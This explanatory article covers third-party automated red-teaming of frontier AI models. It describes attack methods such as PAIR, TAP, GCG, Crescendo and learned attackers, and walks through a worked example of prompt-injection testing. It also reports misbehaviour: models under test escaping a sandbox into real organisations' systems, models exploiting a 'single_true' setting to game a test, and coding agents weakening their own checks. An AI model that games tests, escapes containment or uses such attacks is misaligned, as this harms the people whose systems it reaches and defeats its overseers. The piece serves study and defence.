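# Third-party automated red-teaming of frontier AI models: how it is used, and who checks the testers

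## What is a third-party automated red-teaming platform, and who runs one?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before somebody hostile does. In automated red teaming, a program, often itself an AI model, does most of that work. It writes the attacks, sends them to the model under test and scores the replies. A third-party automated red-teaming platform is a product or service of this kind whose maker neither built the model under test nor belongs to the company that did.

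Such testing used to interest mainly researchers but is now a matter of public policy. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits and have evaluators carry them out, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). People in this debate use "auditor", "evaluator" and "red teamer" almost interchangeably, though the jobs differ quite a lot.

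"Platform" may mean a tool, which is software that anybody can download or license and point at a model, or a service, in which an outside firm's staff run the attacks and hand over the results. Many sellers offer both. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page of its developer documentation, directs readers to a free program called Promptfoo and offers large customers a managed version of the same kind of testing. An audit is broader, since an auditor judges a company's claims and practices and may use red-teaming results as part of the evidence.

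### Safeguards and the attacks on them

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they add filters and monitors that check inputs and outputs. These measures are the model's safeguards, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what they should prevent. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a Bosnian-language article from 2026, describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who writes jailbreaks in his spare time. He took on more than 1,000 challenges in under a year on Arena, a contest site that the testing company Gray Swan runs, and earned $10,000. In the contest that drew him in, people tried to make models reveal medical records or print the complete lyrics of "Hotel California".

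A jailbreak is an attack by the user, whereas in prompt injection the user may well be the victim. Somebody else hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the model reads it and wrongly follows it. This matters more as companies deploy models as agents, which browse, read mail and operate software on a person's behalf. Models differ enormously in how well they resist prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's public comparison of late 2026, attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an Nvidia model that anyone can download.

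Results like these often reach the public through a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks at release. NPR notes that details of how a tester reached a result can be scant. Some outside testers also publish full reports on their own websites.

### Capability evaluation, audit and certification

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes one from late 2024. Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing at Anthropic, launched a thousand copies of an AI program, each with orders to break into a computer or website and steal data. The targets were simulated. Cheng wanted to know how good the model was at hacking, and nobody had to trick it into trying. (His group is called the Frontier Red Team, so a team's name is a poor guide to which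 kind of test it is running.)

Deciding whether to release a model requires both capability evaluations and red teaming. A capability evaluation gives some idea of how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, while red teaming gives some idea of how hard it is to make them fail. Both matter because a weak model with flimsy safeguards may be less worrying than a strong one with decent safeguards.

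A successful red-teaming attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks prove little, because a better attacker might have succeeded. OpenAI acknowledged this in December 2026 when it described using AI agents to attack its own models. The findings depend on the attackers' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem arises in real use, as summarized in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна.

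An audit examines the company. OpenAI agreed in late 2026 to let several outside organisations work with its internal systems, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. One of them, the non-profit Transluce, will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its own models, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is an audit only in a loose sense. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that others wrote, but AI evaluators told NPR that their field has no standards for how they work with developers or what goes into their reports. Some engineers also use "auditing" for automated tests of a model's behaviour, which is much closer to red teaming.

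Certification goes further, with a body formally stating that a product or organisation meets a standard. One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A certifier examines the company's policies and procedures, so a company could hold the certificate and still sell a model that is vulnerable to a simple jailbreak.

### From manual to automated attacks

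Red teaming of AI models borrows from computer security, where companies have long paid penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Early red teamers of language models likewise typed attacks by hand and read the replies. In 2022 *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez and colleagues at DeepMind, described an automated method in which one model wrote test questions for a second and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The same year Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded the evaluation group that became METR, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In 2023 Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, were among the researchers who found that a string of apparently random characters at the end of a request could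 work as a jailbreak, and that a computer could search for such strings automatically. Microsoft's internal red team then built PyRIT, a free framework for attacks on generative AI, which the team's director presented at a workshop that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises. By October 2025 Anthropic had released Petri, a tool in which AI agents hold whole conversations with the model under test, and had tried it on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions. Anthropic's reason for automating, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, was that modern systems behave in far more ways than researchers can check by hand. Companies still use human attackers as well. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for people who could find new weaknesses in two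 of its models, a contest that Weedon (2025) discusses in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, and Gray Swan trains its automated attacker on the attacks that human contestants devise in Arena.

### Why "third party" does not mean "independent"

The term "third party" comes from product testing generally. The first party is the maker, who tests its own product. The second party is a customer or user, such as a bank that attacks a model before building a service on it, and the third party is anyone else. The term is used more loosely in AI, where developers and journalists speak of "third-party evaluators" even when the developer has chosen the tester, agreed the terms and perhaps paid for the work. Readers can therefore infer from the phrase which organisation the tester belongs to, but very little about who decided what to test.

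A developer that runs an outsider's software itself is doing first-party testing with a third-party tool. Promptfoo's project page, for example, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users. In this arrangement, the outsider supplies the program, and the developer's staff decide which attacks to run, for how long, and what to report. The developer gains some of the outsider's expertise, since the software may run attacks its staff would not have thought of, but the outsider does not judge the results.

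A developer may instead hire an outsider, such as Gray Swan, to make the attacks and judge the replies. Gray Swan's sales page for model builders, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers an automated attacker adapted to the customer's own policies, teams of hand-picked human attackers, and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The customer still has a say in the scope, and Gray Swan has a commercial reason to want the next contract. That need not bias the findings, but using a third party doesn't rule out bias.

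Outsiders can also test a model without an invitation once it is on public sale. The research organisation FAR.AI publishes tests of released models and lists them in *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*. In February 2026 it reported on whether leading models would try to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with such requests, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any of them without a jailbreak. Testers who work this way are independent of the developer, but their results come too late to affect the original release and they see only what any customer sees.

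One organisation can fill several of these roles. Gray Swan tests models for paying developers and also runs the public comparison with the prompt-injection figures above, which it says it pays for and controls itself, according to iAfrica. In the reverse of the Promptfoo case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made Anthropic's Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research, according to Anthropic. It therefore seems more useful to ask how independent a particular test was than whether an organisation is independent in general.

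### Who the testers are

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, Andrew Freedman told NPR. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for outside verification of AI companies. Most organisations in the field are commercial firms, developers of open tools, non-profit evaluators or government institutes.

Gray Swan is the commercial firm that system cards have made most visible. It says it appears in 11 recent ones, in its announcement of a $40 million funding round (Link, 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*). Irregular, an Israeli company, concentrates on security and hacking. It has overseen security tests of models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google (Bloomberg, *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*), and it also names the UK government as a partner (Irregular, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*).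 Haize Labs is smaller, with a seed round of $12.5 million (SignalBase, *Haize Labs Closes $12.5M Seed Round for AI Trust & Safety*). General security and software vendors have also moved into testing, some through acquisitions. Red Hat announced in December 2025 that it had bought Chatterbox Labs, a London firm that tests models and sells filters for them. The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

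| Group | Name | What it does | Who owns or runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | Gray Swan | Sells Shade (automated attacks) and Cygnal (a filter that blocks attacks); runs the Arena contests | Private company that Fredrikson and Kolter founded in 2023; Wing and Madrona led its latest funding round |
| Commercial firm | Irregular | Tests models' hacking abilities and security | Private company; Sequoia and Redpoint led its $80 million funding |
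| Commercial firm | Haize Labs | Stress-tests companies' AI systems | Start-up with outside investors |
| Security vendor | Chatterbox Labs | Scores models for risk | Red Hat |
| Open tool | garak | Scans a language model with a library of known attacks | Nvidia |
| Open tool | PyRIT | Framework for building and running attacks | Microsoft |
| Open tool | Promptfoo | Generates attacks on AI applications and compares models | OpenAI |
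| Open tool | Petri | Uses one AI model to draw out misbehaviour in another | Meridian Labs, a non-profit |
| Open tool | Inspect | General framework for running evaluations | The UK's AI Security Institute created it; Anthropic now counts it among Meridian Labs' tools |
| Non-profit evaluator | METR | Tests for dangerous capabilities; investigates incidents | Independent non-profit |
| Evaluator, formerly non-profit | Apollo Research | Tests whether models covertly work against their developers | Public benefit corporation with investors |
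| Non-profit evaluator | Transluce | Studies AI systems and the tests that developers run on them | Independent non-profit |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests advanced models and publishes research | UK government |
| Government institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | US Department of Commerce |

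Several of these entries have changed in the past year or so. Apollo Research, for example, was a non-profit project until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a non-profit could not keep up with demand for its evaluations. The company has taken money from investors and now has a separate arm that builds products to monitor AI coding agents, while philanthropy still funds part of its research. People still tend to group it with METR and Transluce because it does similar work, but its finances now differ from theirs.

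OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, and Promptfoo's project page now describes it as part of OpenAI. The program is still free, and its licence lets anyone inspect and copy the code. However, OpenAI is now using its own tool when it tests with Promptfoo, and Anthropic would be using a competitor's tool if it did the same.

Petri moved in the opposite direction when Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and when its own staff run those tests, they are still not third-party tests. The transfer does give some assurance that no developer can quietly adjust the tool to favour its own models.

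Private and government testing also overlap. The US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, chose a company, Scale AI, as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the government would help create the tests and outside companies would run them, so the government would not have to build costly testing facilities of its own. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute.

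## How does an automated red-teaming run work?

The organisations that test AI models differ in ownership and purpose, but their software mostly works the same way. An attacker, usually a language model, writes messages that might make the system under test, called the target, break its rules. A judge, which may be another model, a simple program or a person, decides whether each attack worked. The software that connects the three and keeps the records is called the harness.

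For example, an online shop might have an AI assistant that answers questions about products and orders. Its instructions contain a discount code so that it can recognise the code when a customer types it in, but it must never reveal the code. The shop hires an outside tester, who sets the attacker 100 goals and allows at most 20 attempts at each.

### From a threat to a report

The tester first has to decide who the attacker is and what counts as a failure. Here the attacker is an ordinary customer who can use only the chat window. Failure is harder to define. For example, it's unclear whether the assistant has revealed the code if it confirms a customer's guess. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak*, the paper on Nvidia's scanner of that name, that nobody can call something an attack on an application without knowing what its builder intended. The shop and the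 tester should therefore write the rule down before they start. Suppose they agree that the assistant fails if it states the code, gives it in altered form, gives part of it, confirms a guess, or puts it in an email or order note. They then write 20 customer situations for each of these five failures, such as a late parcel or a wedding order, which gives them their 100 goals.

A program can also write the goals. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, a user of this open tool describes what the target is for and picks categories of failure, and a model then writes tests for each category, five by default. That would give the shop only 25 tests, so the tester would have to raise the number.

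Next the tester connects the harness to the target. Promptfoo can send attacks to a bare model, to a web service or through a browser, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*. The shop's assistant is a model plus instructions, filters and perhaps tools, so a test of the bare model would miss the protections and weaknesses that come from these additions.

The main loop then runs as follows:

```
for each goal:                                # 100 goals
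    history = empty
    repeat at most 20 times:
        attack = attacker(goal, history)
        if the attacker refuses: log an error, try again
        reply, actions = target(attack)       # new conversation
        verdict = judge(goal, reply, actions)
        save everything
        if verdict is "success": go to the next goal
        add attack, reply and verdict to history
group the successes that are near-duplicates
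write the report
```

The history lets the attacker learn from its failures. Without it, the loop would make 20 unrelated attempts. The saved record also helps people work out later what happened. Microsoft's framework, PyRIT, stores both the original wording of a request and the version it sent (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). Many attacks disguise a request in a cipher or another language, so a reader of the log needs the original wording to see what the attacker was asking for.

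In the shop example, the simplest judge is a text search for the code. It takes almost no compute and catches a plain leak, but it misses a code that the assistant has spelled out in words or broken up with spaces, so the tester adds a model as a second judge. Model judges also make mistakes, and because the verdict also guides the attacker, a bad judge can misdirect the whole run.

Successful attacks are usually repetitive, since an attacker with a working trick tends to reuse it. Software can turn each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group the attacks whose numbers are close. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a red-teaming method from Microsoft, counts a prompt as new only if its similarity to every prompt from the previous three rounds is below 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. However, two attacks that look nothing alike may exploit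 the same gap in the assistant's instructions, so a person still has to read the successful attacks to work out how many separate problems there are.

### What the shop's run costs

Each complete attempt needs one call to the attacker, one to the target and one to the judge. With 100 goals and up to 20 attempts per goal, the upper limit is 100 × 20 = 2,000 calls to each of the three, or 6,000 in total. The real number is lower because the harness moves on to the next goal as soon as an attempt succeeds. If 12 goals are achieved after a total of 84 attempts, and the other 88 goals use all 20 attempts each, the run makes 84 + (88 × 20) = 1,844 attempts.

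Suppose also that the attacker refuses 31 times to write an attack. This does happen, since most capable models have safety training of their own. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart*, a guide to an open toolkit for building and testing agents, warns that its default attacker model can decline the role, which then shows up in the results as errors. Nothing reaches the target in those cases, so the target and the judge receive 1,813 calls each, and the total comes to 5,470. The final report might look like this:

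| Failure | Goals | Goals breached | Attempts used | Separate weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the code | 20 | 1 | 394 | 1 |
| Gives it in altered form | 20 | 5 | 331 | 2 |
| Gives part of it | 20 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Confirms a guess | 20 | 4 | 338 | 1 |
| Puts it in an email or order note | 20 | 2 | 381 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **12** | **1,844** | **5** |

*Calls: attacker 1,844; target 1,813; judge 1,813. Errors: 31 refusals by the attacker.*

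A real report would add the assistant's version, the run's settings and a transcript of each breach. It would also have to define its success rate, because researchers use "attack success rate" for two different figures. Here, the attacker breached 12% of the goals, but only 0.7% of the attacks that reached the target worked. Gautam and colleagues score their method by the share of attempts that succeed. *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's paper on an automated attacker (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

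The shop would probably learn most from the individual rows. Confirming a guess was the easiest failure to cause, taking an average of four or five attempts per success, and the shop could fix it by using ordinary software instead of the model to check codes. The tester can then replay the 12 successful attacks against the repaired assistant, perhaps ten times each, which takes 120 calls to the target, 120 to the judge and none to the attacker. Repetition is necessary because a model may answer the same message differently each time. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team gives this as one of its reasons for automating, since many repeated tests allow an estimate of how likely a failure is. Strands Agents recommends keeping the successful cases as a permanent test set.

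Microsoft ran a real test much like this one, in which Lopez Munoz and colleagues used PyRIT to attack Gandalf, a game where a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. The attacker, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, extracted the passwords from the first four levels. It had a considerable advantage because it kept a record of its earlier attempts, while the chatbot began afresh each time and could not detect persistent probing. A real shop could remove that advantage by watching for customers who keep asking about discount codes. A test that connects directly to the model would bypass this monitoring and might make the shop look more vulnerable than it is.

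### Where the attacks come from

The shop's tester could replay a library of known attacks instead of using an attacker model. garak mostly works this way, and its stored tests can send thousands of prompts in a run. With 20 stored attacks per goal, the shop would pay for at most 2,000 target calls and no attacker calls. Libraries are also good for comparing two versions of a model, since both face the same attacks. But Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan is brittle and covers only a limited part of what somebody might type. Developers have also often already patched their models against simple disguises such as ciphers, according to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*. A good score may therefore mean only that the model resists attacks its developer has already seen.

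An attacker model that revises its attempts is more flexible. In PAIR (Chao et al., 2023), the attacker reads the target's reply, adjusts its message and tries again. Crescendo (2024) begins with harmless messages and escalates over the course of a conversation. Both methods need only ordinary access to the target (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, 2026), so an outside tester can use them on a commercial model. Each attempt requires an extra call to the attacker model.

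There is some evidence that revising its attempts makes an attacker more successful. Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of queries to a target. The attacker either made independent attempts or worked in sequence and could see its earlier results. More queries helped in both cases, but the sequential attacker succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model trained only to be helpful, so it presumably refused less than the models that most outsiders can rent.

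An attacker that revises its attempts can still get stuck on a poor idea. Tree search deals with this by following several ideas at once. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes several variants at each step, and the method drops the weak ones and develops the rest. Other methods are modelled on evolution. AutoDAN changes and recombines prompts with a genetic algorithm, and Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, searches for attacks that are varied as well as effective. These methods cost more because they make more calls. If the shop's attacker wrote four variants at each of 20 steps, it could make up to 8,000 calls instead of 2,000. Pruning also depends on early judgements, so the search may abandon an approach that would have worked two steps later.

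PAIR and TAP change the prompts, but researchers wrote the procedure that produces them once and left it alone. Gautam and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite the procedure itself. The agent edits the attack program, runs it for five minutes against a set of targets, reads the results and keeps the edit only if the score has gone up. The score is

S = 0.60 × success + 0.10 × (diversity + novelty + categories + targets)

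Success is the share of attempts in which at least two of three judge models classify the response as harmful help. Diversity measures how much the prompts differ from each other, and novelty is the share of prompts that pass the 0.85 test above. The last two terms reward the program for succeeding across many kinds of harm and against many targets. Without these smaller terms, the agent could score well by repeating one technique.

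To test whether the improvement came from rewriting the program, the researchers ran three versions of the agent for 30 rounds each against GPT-4.1. The version that could only adjust numerical settings averaged a 46% success rate in the later rounds. One that could also add new written techniques reached 64%, and one with full freedom to edit the program reached 79%. GPT-4.1 was an old model by then, so the ranking of the three versions is probably more informative than the exact success rates. The researchers spent just $116 and about 15.4 hours to produce two sets of 200 attack prompts, using only access that any customer can buy.

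Some other methods require access to the model's internals. The jailbreak strings that Fredrikson, Kolter and others found in 2023 came from one of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It calculates which small changes to a string would most increase the chance that the model complies, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The calculation needs the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT. They can only run the search on an open model and hope that the result also works on the closed one. Derczynski and colleagues called such attacks highly transferable in 2024, but Wallace and colleagues wrote two years later that they have difficulty transferring to new models. Developers may have trained against them in the meantime. Promptfoo rates GCG as expensive and estimates that it raises the success rate by at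 most 10%, compared with 20–30% for a simple cipher and 70–90% for the better conversational attacks. These are a vendor's own estimates, but they suggest that GCG is no longer much use for testing finished applications.

OpenAI took the most expensive route with GPT-Red, training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In each round, the software picks a task and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as one search result. The attacker tries out attacks on a defending model, then submits a final one. Automatic checks give it zero reward if that attack breaks the rules. Otherwise, the defender continues its task with the planted text in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting and for finishing its original task, because rewarding resistance alone could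 teach it to refuse everything. Both sides improve together, and the attacker faces varied defenders so that it doesn't just learn the quirks of one.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers had on scenarios from a late-2025 prompt-injection contest, and that it reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. This is the developer's account of its own tool. GPT-Red also had access to information that an outside attacker would normally lack: sometimes the full record of what the defender did, and often the probabilities the defender had assigned to its words. It used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, so most testing firms could not copy the method.

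OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. I expect that model to do well against GPT-Red whether or not it does well against other attackers, which seems like a good reason to bring in a third party whose attacker was trained separately.

Human competitions supply some of those different habits. Contestants find attacks, the organiser keeps the transcripts, and software replays or varies them against later models. Gray Swan, whose automated attacker learns from such material, offers to measure both whether a model can be broken and how much effort that takes. The contests require prize money and time, and contestants concentrate on the goals that earn prizes. Replays also become less informative over time. Wallace and colleagues point out that collections of human attacks are limited in size, so a model can learn the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to somebody who adapts.

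The newest attackers, from 2025 and 2026, write programs or learn from millions of attempts, but older algorithms are still used as parts of larger systems. PyRIT includes PAIR, TAP, GCG and Crescendo. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent that takes a user's goal in plain English and chooses from more than 45 attacks. Their main demonstration relied on TAP.

### When the target can act

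If the shop's assistant can send email, it may refuse in the chat window but still email the code to the attacker. The judge therefore needs a record of the assistant's actions as well as its words. This can make judging easier, since a simple program can check whether any outgoing message contained the code. Strands Agents scores the full record of each attack, including tool use, for every attack strategy. Promptfoo can test whether a coding agent reads marked dummy files outside its workspace, or weakens the checks on its own code instead of fixing the code.

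In a prompt-injection test of the shop's assistant, the tester might plant the hidden instruction in a product review. The rules have to limit what the attacker may change, or it will succeed by using access that no outsider has. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red alter a single tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instruction files or how the search tool works.

Testers often simulate the tools that the target model uses, because few would connect a model under attack to a real email account. In Petri, an "auditor" model plays the user, invents the tools and makes up what they return. This saves weeks of engineering, but the result can look fake, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes early auditors that created tools with vague names, stopped after one refusal or kept pressing the target until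 it misbehaved. Anthropic reduced these habits but did not eliminate them.

Later versions use more real material. An add-on runs the target inside the actual software of a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with its real instructions and tool definitions, although the auditor still makes up most of the tool results (Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*). Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how much such material helps in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. Their "realism win rate" reflects how often a simulated transcript passes for the real one in a side-by-side comparison, so 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. In tests of whether models cheat on coding tasks, giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but most simulations were still recognisable.

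The alternative is to give the model working tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In one example from the UK AI Security Institute's guide to Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, an agent gets a command line in a sandbox and three attempts to find a hidden piece of text. The scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains that text. Real tools make the test more convincing, but they also make isolation critical, and in 2026 some models under test reached real systems.

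Tests with many steps also cost more. If the shop's assistant makes five model calls per attempt, for steps such as looking up an order or reading the returns policy, the 1,813 attacks that reached it would take 9,065 target calls. Petri's auditor can avoid some of these calls by rewinding a conversation to an earlier point and trying another approach. A real customer can't rewind a conversation, so this method is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how easily somebody would exploit them.

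### How five common tools divide the work

The main open tools automate different parts of all this. Some come with attacks, while others mostly run whatever test the user has written.

| Tool | What the user supplies | What the tool generates | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | A connection to the target and a choice of tests | Prompts from its library, variations on them and some adaptive conversations | A log of every prompt, a list of failures and a summary page |
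| PyRIT | Python code that selects the target, goal, attack and scoring method | Disguised prompts and multi-turn attacks | A searchable record of conversations and scores |
| Promptfoo | A settings file with the target, its purpose, categories of failure and attack strategies | Tests suited to that purpose, then follow-up attacks | Failures by type and severity, with suggested fixes |
| Petri | A scenario in plain English | A simulated user, tools and conversation | Transcripts, summaries and scores for many kinds of behaviour |
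| Inspect | Test cases, the steps for running them and a scoring method | The target's run through those steps | Detailed logs and overall results |

*Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute, leaves the most work to the user. It includes ready-made evaluations, but it is mainly a framework for building other tools, such as Petri. A company with no AI specialists would get further with garak or Promptfoo. A research group with an unusual question, such as whether a model would sabotage its own monitoring, would probably prefer Petri, since standard libraries are unlikely to contain the right test.

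Petri still needs a person to think of the scenario. Anthropic found that models were not very good at inventing scenarios and strategies from scratch, though they could turn one good scenario into many similar ones. Bloom, a companion tool, writes the scenarios and a 1–10 scoring guide from a short description of the behaviour (Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*). Petri is better suited to a broad search, and Bloom to a close study of one behaviour.

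The tools also judge responses differently. garak uses keyword searches and small classifiers, which take little compute but detect only a narrow range of failures. Promptfoo uses GPT-5 by default both to write attacks and to judge the responses, according to Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*. Users can change both settings, but keeping the defaults would make a test of an OpenAI product look less independent, because GPT-5 is itself an OpenAI model.

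For its first large trial of Petri, Anthropic used five models from three companies as both auditors and judges, in all 25 combinations. Each target went through 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. It also cautions that Petri's scores rarely mean much in absolute terms, because many scenarios aren't designed to provoke the behaviour being scored. The scores are more useful for comparing models tested on the same scenarios.

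A tester can have garak sort the same failures under any of several published lists of AI risks, and Derczynski and colleagues note that different groupings produce different headline results. The tester's choice of list may therefore change what a customer who reads only the summary page sees as the main problem.

Dheekonda and colleagues complain that garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all make users configure attacks and interpret the output themselves. Their own agent does both, and they report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout without any human-written code. Dreadnode has an obvious interest in this comparison, and a result against one open model from 2025 is weak evidence about newer closed ones. When an agent picks the attacks, anyone who relies on the findings also needs the log to find out which attacks it never tried.

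## How do AI developers use outside testers and tools before release?

AI developers have their own staff and software for attacking new models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives three reasons to use outsiders as well in its report on third-party assessments. Outsiders can check the developer's own tests (confirmation), test the model by other methods (robustness), or supply skills that the developer lacks (supplementation). The report describes what the Forum's members do or have considered doing, so it is better evidence of what developers want from outsiders than of what outsiders achieve.

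### What the outsiders are for

A tester can confirm a result by running the same test again, which is most useful when a model has scored just below a danger threshold. It can also review the method, such as whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. Or it can check the developer's whole argument, from the test results to the claim that the model is safe. Re-running a flawed test does not always reveal the flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired a test of protein binding because some interim versions of its models had worked out that each question had only one right answer, from a setting in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. An outsider who re-ran the test without reading the transcripts would have missed this.

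Most red teaming falls under robustness, since the outside testers choose their own methods. The Forum argues that a safety claim is stronger if several testers reach it using different methods. It also acknowledges that results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks may be found only after release, when many more people are looking for them.

In supplementation, the outsider works more or less as extra staff. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might design a test that the developer then runs itself. This may greatly improve the test, but nobody is checking the developer. When a system card thanks outside experts, it is worth finding out whether they helped in this way or worked more independently.

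OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. The best-documented review concerned gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI's staff tried to retrain it into a dangerous assistant for biology or hacking to see whether somebody else could. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its procedure and results with reviewers. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

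As part of its assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology specialists "helpful-only" versions of its models, which answer even harmful requests. The specialists tried scenarios of their own and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. No novices took part, so the novice scores are the specialists' guesses.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The exchange showed that rivals could agree on access, but the models were already on sale, so it could not affect their release. Competitors also have an incentive to find fault with each other's models.

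### From the contract to the test

Outside testers sign a non-disclosure agreement before OpenAI gives them confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. It also reviews what they want to publish, and METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. (The evaluators who began working inside the company in November 2026 have separate rules, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out.)

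The developer and tester then have to agree on what the tester may attack and what the model may access during the test. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular for leaving test systems connected to the live internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, and Claude models then got into three organisations' real systems. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it now plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test together with its customers.

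Developers and outside testers also have to agree on what counts as a finding, which can greatly change the reported result. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards before its release in September 2026. OpenAI judged jailbreaks first by how wide a range of prohibited uses they opened up, and then by how much they worsened the model's performance. It reports that the firms found no jailbreaks that met these criteria, though they may well have found some that fell short of them. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI then took measures against them. Its staff had some advantages, since they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of the internal effort used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on the target model alone.

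Developers then decide which version to have tested and whether to leave the safeguards on. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received several versions of Astra. It used the helpful-only version, without safeguards, to measure what the model could do. On a test of reproducing biological AI models from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio also tested a safeguarded version to measure what an ordinary user could get. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

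### Two or three days

Outside testers often have little time. Irregular says it usually has about 48 to 72 hours to deliver a typical job, which involves at least thousands of simulations on the model awaiting release and at least one older model for comparison.

If a job contains 3,000 simulations and a person needs ten minutes to read each record, reading them all would take 500 hours, or about seven people working day and night for the full 72 hours. Ten minutes is probably optimistic, since some of these simulations run to hundreds of steps. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, but Irregular says existing monitoring tools are poor at it, because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks suspicious.

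Short jobs can also miss rare behaviour. Models left Irregular's test environment in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, a job of 3,000 simulations would have at most about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one such case.

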